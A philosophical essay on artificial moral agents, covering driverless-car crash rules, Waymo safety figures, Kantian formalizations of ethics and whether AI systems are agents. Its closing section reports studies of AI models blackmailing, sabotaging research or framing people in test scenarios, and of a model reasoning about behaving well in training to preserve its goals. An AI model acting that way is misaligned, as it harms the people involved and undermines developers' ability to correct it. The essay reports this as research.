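If engineers write the rule "steer towards the fewest pedestrians" a year before a crash, they have already decided that the number of pedestrians matters and their ages don't, and the car only has to count. It seems that humans have made the moral choice and that the car is a safe machine with a safety feature. *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) describes ethics settings in this way, as a means of programming morally significant human decisions into machines.

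Formosa and Ryan's example is especially open to this objection. They count the car as an explicit ethical agent because its program represents a moral principle. But a second car could run a program that minimises a number labelled "cost" and steer identically in every crash. It is hard to see why the label should make one car a moral agent and leave the other at the level of a cash machine. Formosa and Ryan accept that the line between levels 2 and 3 is sometimes unclear, but they rely on this car as their example throughout.

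They also argue that a car could choose better than a driver, because a driver can only act on instinct in the last second, while the car may have time to take moral considerations into account. But if the car follows a fixed rule, the engineers, not the car, weighed those considerations when they set the rule.

A better answer would be that applying a rule still takes judgment. A nurse who follows a committee's triage protocol has to judge which patient it puts first, and we do not say that the committee made that judgment. A car that weighed several considerations, using weights learned from thousands of cases, might reach a verdict that no engineer foresaw, and it would be odd to say that the engineers had chosen that verdict. Such a car is a more convincing AMA than the one that counts. But it is also harder to predict, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins's complaint about trust applies again,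 and a cautious manufacturer would probably choose the car that counts.

Formosa and Ryan have therefore shown that an instruction to make a car safe does not settle whose safety comes first, but not that the car, rather than its designers, must do the moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could agree that engineers need ethics while denying that cars need it.

### Who should choose the rule

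Somebody has to choose the rule in either case. The 2021 paper listed users, manufacturers and regulators as candidates but left the question open. *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings* (Formosa 2022) takes it up because, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, philosophers have discussed what cars should choose much more than who gets to decide. The main options are a personal ethics setting, which each user controls, and a mandatory one.

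A personal setting seems to respect the user's autonomy. Soltanzadeh and colleagues also argue that customizable settings would help with responsibility, presumably because users could be asked to answer for the rule they picked. But a crash rule affects other people at least as much as the user. Someone who tells the car to protect its occupants at any cost puts pedestrians at risk without their agreement, and if most users do this, each is in more danger as a pedestrian. The Formula of Humanity seems to require at least a mandatory minimum, since pedestrians could not reasonably agree to a rule that gives their lives no weight. A mandatory setting is what Formosa elsewhere treats as a no-way-out design, but its purpose is to stop users from deciding what happens to others. Its drawbacks are that it imposes one answer to a disputed question and may put off buyers.

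In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović adds the option of having no ethics setting. In an unavoidable crash, a car without one might brake hard and stay in its lane, and somebody might still die, but nobody would have ranked the possible victims beforehand.

### What the crash figures support

Formosa and Ryan's case for driverless cars depended on their potential to save lives, and there is now evidence of that potential. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,025. The comparison is Waymo's own, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, advises some caution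 about the method.

A smaller independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar pattern. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) cautions that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers, but the difference is large in both analyses.

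This is good evidence for deploying such cars. It also counts against insisting on envelopment, because Loupia reports larger gains for pedestrians and cyclists, whom Robbins's zones would exclude.

Waymo's record suggests how much safety engineering can achieve by itself. A car can cut injuries by 82% by seeing further, braking earlier and never driving drunk, without ever choosing between two people. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence for giving cars moral judgment, although Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), a review from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, list its cars alongside AI systems for triage and courts and write that the success of such systems "underscores the need for AMAs".

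Forced choices between victims may also be the wrong focus for the ethics of driving. In the trolley problem, a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Very few philosophers now think this is a perfect analogy for driverless cars, according to the publisher's description of *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (2022), the collection that contains Formosa's chapter. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), written for the same collection, argues that firms should distribute risk fairly as well as reduce injuries. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. Such routine choices raise moral questions that injury totals leave out, though here too engineers could decide beforehand how to weigh the risks.

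### Disagreement, servitude, responsibility and trust

Formosa and Ryan answer nine objections to artificial moral agents and defend seven reasons for building them. One objection is that people will never agree on which ethics to program. They reply that people broadly agree on some matters, such as the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics, and make moral decisions every day despite disagreeing. That is true, but one driver's decision does not bind other drivers, whereas a rule programmed into a million cars applies one disputed opinion to all of them. Reiter and colleagues call the danger "normative lock-in", meaning that machines could preserve one generation's moral views after people have changed their minds. Manufacturers can update software quickly, so the lock-in would more likely come from companies and regulators that don't want to reopen the question.

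Another objection is that people want robots to serve them, and it would be wrong to keep moral agents as slaves. Formosa and Ryan answer that most robots need no moral reasoning and that a car which counts pedestrians has no moral status. People might still have an indirect reason not to mistreat an advanced humanoid robot, since doing so could encourage them to mistreat humans. A conscious level 4 machine would have rights, but they see this as a reason to treat it well, not to avoid making it, just as the wrongness of enslaving children is no reason not to have them. The comparison is weak, because companies build robots to do work and parents don't usually have children for that. A company forbidden to use the machine would lose its main reason for building it and might be tempted to deny that it was conscious.

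Responsibility is a more immediate problem. If a machine's decision kills someone, people may blame the machine instead of its makers, or find that nobody is fully responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Formosa and Ryan think the law can fill such gaps by making manufacturers or owners liable, or by requiring users to pay into an insurance scheme. They compare the owner of an AMA to a dog owner, who answers for the dog without fully controlling it. But a dog owner can train the dog or put it on a lead, while the owner of a self-driving car cannot inspect or rewrite its software, so the comparison fits the manufacturer better. Reiter and colleagues consider four options for compensation: the developer pays, the owner pays, nobody pays, or the state pays out of a tax on AMAs. A payment would compensate the victim's family without establishing who ought to have acted differently.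 Reiter and colleagues also worry that organisations could use AMAs as a "moral buffer" against blame.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that we rely on machines but trust only people, because only people can betray us. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. Giving a machine morals may reduce the first kind, because a bomb that won't explode when it detects a child is less predictable than an ordinary bomb. But it may increase the second kind if users know what values guide the machine. They conclude that trust doesn't settle whether machines should be given morals, which seems right. They are less convincing when they add that people already blame robots and can therefore feel let down by them, because having the feeling doesn't make it appropriate.

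They deal with the remaining objections more briefly:

- Programmers may be unable to turn ethics into code, but nobody could write down how to play expert Go either, and programs learned it.
- General-purpose AMAs might share the dangers of superintelligence, though domain-specific ones would not, and ethical constraints might make later systems safer.
- The money might do more good in hospitals or schools, but no other field of research has to prove that it is the best possible use of funds.
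- Care robots and weapons call for special caution or even bans, which leaves other uses open.
- Moral deskilling is a reason to limit what people hand over.

Many of these replies amount to saying that an objection is a reason to develop artificial moral agents (AMAs) carefully, not to abandon them. Formosa and Ryan point out, for example, that a single AMA in a laboratory would not deskill anyone. This does not answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who wanted a moratorium on commercial products and were content for academics to keep studying the issues.

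Formosa and Ryan grant that inevitability, one of the positive reasons for building AMAs, does not by itself justify anything. They think building AMAs could teach us about ethics, and they cite the Andersons' claim that their program MedEthEx had extracted from expert judgments a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. They also think AMAs could prevent misuse of technology better than simple devices can. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had imagined a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but whose car detects the alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan reply that an AMA could take her situation into account, while a simple breathalyser cannot. But the car would have to detect that she was in danger, and any drunk driver could claim to be. A button that starts the car and alerts the police would leave the decision to her.

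### Can a machine act at all?

Sison and Redín, who work on business ethics at the University of Navarra, think that both sides neglected to say what a moral agent is. They take their account from Aristotle. A voluntary action begins in the agent, who knows what they are doing and wants some end. Sison and Redín argue that machines have no wants and get their goals from programmers, so they can select means but never ends. They also use Aristotle's distinction between making and doing. A chair is a good chair whatever its maker's motives were, but giving money to the poor for publicity is not generous. They think machines only make things, so machines can be useful but not virtuous.

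The argument works against some of Formosa and Ryan's language. They borrow Moor's phrase that explicit agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", which recalls Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely doing what duty requires. A car that counts pedestrians does nothing from duty in Kant's sense, and a Kantian like Formosa should agree. But the argument is weaker against their practical proposal. Formosa and Ryan don't claim that level 3 machines have a will, and they could give up the word "agent" while still wanting machines to respond to moral considerations. The fact that a machine's goals come from outside it also can't be decisive by itself, since on Formosa's account of autonomy, a painter's wish to paint may come from upbringing and still be the painter's own.

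Sison and Redín respond that machines face moral conflicts only if people put them in those situations, and that the law could require a human to stay in control. This works for triage and medication, but a human has no time to think in the last half second before a crash, whatever the law requires. The choice is therefore whether to allow driverless cars on the road. In 2021, Sison and Redín cited a forecast that these cars would take thirty years to transform transport. Now that they have covered 271 million miles without a driver, keeping them off the road looks like giving up much more than it did then.

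Reiter and colleagues agree more with van Wynsberghe and Robbins than with the paper they build on. They suggest that AMAs may be best as tools that assist human decisions, because nobody has solved the problems of responsibility and ethical rigidity. Of the ten recent papers they reviewed, only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing AMAs, two opposed it and seven were neutral. One reviewer chose the papers by following citations, so these counts do not measure expert opinion. Their suggestion suits the triage robot, which can propose an order of treatment for a nurse to approve, but it has the same difficulty with the car as Sison and Redín's suggestion.

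### What would settle the dispute over safety

For cars, the dispute depends partly on facts that injury totals do not include. Companies could search their records of crashes and near misses for cases in which every available manoeuvre endangered someone, but different manoeuvres endangered different people. Researchers could then simulate those cases with two cars, one that always brakes hard in its lane and another that weighs who would be at risk. If the car that always brakes did about as well, by standards that both pedestrians and passengers could accept, van Wynsberghe and Robbins would be right that a safe car is enough.

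If the second car did better, the researchers would need to check whether engineers could have specified its choices in advance. If a short list of rules reproduced those choices, whoever wrote the list would have made the moral decisions. Formosa and Ryan would have the stronger case if the car also did better in situations that no one had anticipated and no list covered. For triage robots and medication reminders, a hospital could run a trial in which some machines decide and others refer each conflict to a nurse, and count how often waiting for the nurse harms a patient and how often the nurse overrules the machine.

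## Whether AI systems are agents and whether they are owed duties

Sison and Redín doubted that machines can act at all, and Formosa now partly agrees. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argue that current AI systems lack even the most basic kind of agency. They also suggest that a future machine might have moral duties without being owed any. The paper came out in 2026 as a chapter in a Springer collection on human autonomy.

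### The bacterium, the bear and the chatbot

Formosa and colleagues define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and they don't think it requires consciousness. They count a bacterium as a basic agent because it swims towards nutrients and away from toxins.

Autonomous agency is more demanding. An autonomous agent sets and ranks its own goals, has worthwhile options to choose from, and can examine and change its values. It also needs the competencies and authenticity that Formosa requires for personal autonomy.

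Moral agents are subject to moral requirements and can deserve blame for ignoring them. A bear that steals food from campers is conscious and has a goal, but nobody thinks it deserves blame.

Formosa and colleagues rank current AI systems below bacteria as agents. Developers decide in advance what a system will optimise, so its goals are not really its own. A language model answers from what it learned in training and does not learn from events as they happen. It also has no body to keep alive, a point drawn from enactivism, the theory that thinking grows out of an organism's ongoing interaction with its surroundings.

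They think AI is further still from autonomy. A chatbot can write "I respect myself" without the self-understanding that self-respect requires. They compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, because developers use data and feedback to impose "values" that the systems cannot critically revise. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Several Claude models are among its listed authors, which slightly complicates the idea that developers impose these values.

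The comparison with oppression proves less than it seems to. All children get their first values from other people, and Formosa's landscape painter is still autonomous. AI must therefore fail to qualify as autonomous because it cannot revise its values, not because they came from others. Oppression also wrongs people because they already have a capacity for self-government, and it leaves their status dignity intact. A chatbot can be oppressed only if it has this capacity, in which case the comparison is a reason to treat it better.

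### What changed between 2021 and 2025

In 2021, Formosa and Ryan said that an artificial moral agent (AMA) needs interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and they counted a car that steers towards the fewest pedestrians as an AMA. The 2025 paper takes the same three criteria from a 2004 article by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, but concludes that systems much more capable than this car fail to meet them. In the 2025 paper's view, the car still has machine autonomy, but this no longer makes it an agent.

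The 2025 paper adds two requirements that might explain the change. An agent must pursue goals it has set itself, and it must be embodied. Taken at face value, neither requirement separates the bacterium from the car. The bacterium's goal of seeking sugar came from evolution, and the car has a body and sensors. A better explanation is that the bacterium's activity keeps it alive, so events can be good or bad for it, while the car has no comparable stake in where it drives.

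That is a principled distinction, but it makes agency nearly a biological notion, and better software alone would not give a car agency. It also fits poorly with the rest of the paper, because the future AMA that Formosa and colleagues imagine would get its goals from designers too. They say only that it might need a body "or at least the ability to sense and respond to its environment", which driverless cars already have. They seem to hold current systems to a stricter standard than future ones.

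The two papers are easier to reconcile if they use "agent" in different senses. The 2021 paper was about what a machine can do, which is mainly what a hospital choosing a triage robot needs to know, while the 2025 paper is about what kind of thing the machine is. On this reading, the practical case for AMAs still holds, but Sison and Redín were right to object to the name. The 2025 paper also sets a higher standard for moral agency. It suggests that a machine might count as a limited moral agent only if it can handle a variety of new moral problems, which rules out a car that can only count pedestrians.

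### A moral agent that nobody could wrong

Torturing the bear for fun would wrong it, so the bear is a moral patient, a being to whom others have moral duties, even though it has no duties itself. Formosa and colleagues ask whether a machine could be the reverse. Their argument has two premises:

1. A machine could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious.
2. Only conscious beings can be moral patients.
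3. Therefore, a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

To support the first premise, they imagine a system that picks out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighs competing principles and decides well across many new cases. For the second, they draw on Jonathan Birch's work on sentience. They hold that a moral patient must be able to register that its interests have been advanced or frustrated. Most animals do this through pleasant and unpleasant feelings. A "Vulcan" with no such feelings could still do it by consciously recognising that somebody had frustrated its plans, but both ways require consciousness.

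The philosopher Kenneth Himma would reject the first premise. On the standard view he set out in 2009, moral agents must be able to deliberate freely and rationally and to understand moral concepts, both of which require consciousness. Formosa and colleagues admit that what looks like moral deliberation in a machine may be sophisticated pattern matching. In a footnote, they say they are exploring what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness, not arguing that it doesn't. They also say that the second premise needs more defence than they give it and may conflict with the idea that we have duties to ecosystems.

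One could defend both premises by saying that deliberation depends on what a system does with reasons, while having interests depends on what things are like for the system. But moral agents are supposed to be capable of deserving blame, and it is hard to see what blame would mean for a machine that cannot experience anything. If "limited" moral agency does not include blame, it also does not include what the bear lacked.

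Floridi and Sanders reject the conclusion instead. Their broad conception of moral agency can include machines, so they do not dispute the first premise. But they called the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing could affect such an agent. This seems to confuse two senses of "affect". Spilled coffee can ruin a server without wronging it. A machine could likewise be damaged or reprogrammed without having interests that give anyone duties towards it.

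Formosa's own Kantianism creates a harder problem, because he grounds status dignity in a latent or developed capacity for morality. If a limited moral agent has that capacity, it should have dignity, and people should owe it respect. Formosa could reply that a limited capacity is not the kind that confers dignity, or that dignity also requires consciousness. The second reply fits the 2025 paper better, but it means a capacity for morality is no longer enough for dignity.

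John Danaher urges caution about denying moral standing to machines that behave like beings that have it. Formosa and colleagues answer that there may be practical reasons to treat such machines as moral patients, but that they would not really be moral patients if they lacked consciousness. This is true on their view, but it doesn't help a developer who cannot tell whether a system is conscious, which is the situation caution is meant for.

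### Building moral reasoning into machines

The idea of a limited moral agent is more plausible if there is a way to build one. In a top-down approach, programmers supply general principles and the machine applies them to each case. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples. A hybrid approach, which Formosa and colleagues take from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, uses moral principles to supervise what the machine learns.

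Bottom-up learning can produce verdicts that nobody can explain. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements. An early version's verdict was that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. For Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, the deeper problem is that facts about what people do or believe do not establish what they ought to do. Olson therefore works top-down from Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tests people's reasons for acting, so programmers don't need to list every forbidden act.

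Formosa prefers the Formula of Humanity, and others had already tried to turn that into code. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give a program a causal model of a situation. The model lists the possible actions, their consequences, the goal of each action, and whom each event affects for better or worse. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them. On the narrower of two definitions, it treats someone as a means if it affects them through something that helps to bring about a goal. The program permits an action if, for every person *p*:

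*Means(p) → End(p)*

If Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased, the program forbids it, even though everyone benefits, because Alice's happiness is merely a means to Celia's. If Bob also makes Alice's happiness a goal, the program permits it. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they cannot handle Kant's example of someone who wastes a talent, because laziness harms nobody in the model.

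The model also does not account for consent. In Formosa's taxi example, the passenger does no wrong because the driver has agreed to the fare. Lindner and Bentzen instead require that one of the passenger's goals be for the driver to earn money. Their definitions allow a doctor to lie to a patient for the patient's own good, since the patient benefits from the goal, and this looks like a clear violation of the Formula of Humanity. The program forbids a false promise to repay a loan, but the reason is that the lender loses money, not that the borrower hid the terms.

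### One maxim, worked through

Olson's formal logic, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, tests maxims of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". In one example, Karli wants money to travel, and her maxim is to get it from her friend Jan by promising to repay it, which she does not intend to do. The test is whether her plan could still work in a world where everyone with her purpose acted as she does.

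1. Olson replaces the names with variables to obtain a universal law: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. In symbols, ∀x (Wills(x, Money(x)) → ∃y FalsePromise(x, y)).
2. The system also needs some facts. Somebody besides Karli wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.
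3. Under the universal law, that other person makes a false promise. Lenders then stop believing promises, so Karli's promise would not get her the money.
4. But in acting on her maxim, Karli assumes that her promise will get her the money. She is committed to the promise both working and not working, so the maxim is impermissible.

This is close to Kant's own reasoning, but the last fact in step 2 is too strong. If one false promise anywhere destroys all trust, Karli's promise is enough to make Jan disbelieve her. The contradiction then appears without the universal law, although the test is supposed to derive it from that law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most". A repaired version would probably still count Formosa's harmless Sunday tennis player as acting wrongly.

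The result also depends on how someone words the maxim. Singh's earlier system, which uses proof-checking software, included an action's circumstances as well as its purpose. It could distinguish a lie, which works only if someone believes it, from a joke, which doesn't depend on belief. But including circumstances lets people tailor their maxims. A man could pass the test with a maxim of lying for money whenever his name is John Doe, because too few people share the name to destroy trust. Olson leaves out circumstances to avoid this, but the same difficulty arises with descriptions of the action. Murdering Jan also "destroys a collection of cells", and the logic might permit it under that description.

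Choosing the right description requires the moral sensitivity that Formosa wants schools to teach. A language model might be able to supply that sensitivity, but much of the moral judgement would then come from what the model had learned and not from Kant's principle, so a Kantian machine of this kind would be a hybrid of the two.

### Evidence from 2026

The behavior of recent AI systems provides some evidence about whether AI is too rigid to be an agent, but it does not show whether these systems are conscious.

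AI evaluators now measure how long a task a system can complete without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3. It attributed much of this growth to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that public models are still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

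It is therefore hard to argue that these systems only react mechanically to prompts. A model that notices its approach has failed and tries another is adaptable in an ordinary sense. But people still set the tasks, and a model can correct itself during a task without learning anything that lasts, so the objections about self-set goals and lasting learning remain. Models are also worse at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Moral decisions often have no checkable answer either, so a long time horizon is weak evidence of moral competence.

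*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic experiment, bears more directly on moral reasoning. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%, but examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own dilemmas worked as well as training it on a set of temptation examples 28 times larger. Claude had first rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, and without this step the misbehavior rate was 19%.

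This is close to the hybrid approach, since written principles shaped the examples. The model also applied what it learned from giving advice to situations in which it had to act, which is evidence against the view that AI is confined to rigid rules. But the experiment cannot show whether the model was deliberating or had learned a richer pattern, because the reasons in the training text also gave it more information about what its developers want. The objection that developers impose a model's values still applies, since Anthropic chose the principles. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so a model can apparently learn values without fully adopting them as its own.

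Formosa and colleagues say that AI lacks the self-awareness needed to examine its own values. Højmark and Newman (2026) report some evidence against this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced in training and become more likely later, and it sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. It did this without being prompted, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

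The model represented itself as something that lasts beyond the current task and whose behaviour can change, and autonomous agency seems to require at least that. But it mostly tried to preserve its goals rather than evaluate whether they were good, and it seemed to treat them as what its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of seeking reward during training, which would make it less like self-examination.

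They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals. By the standards of the 2025 paper, a model that questioned its developers' values and revised them for itself would be closer to autonomy than one that simply accepted them. It might also be harder for its developers to correct.
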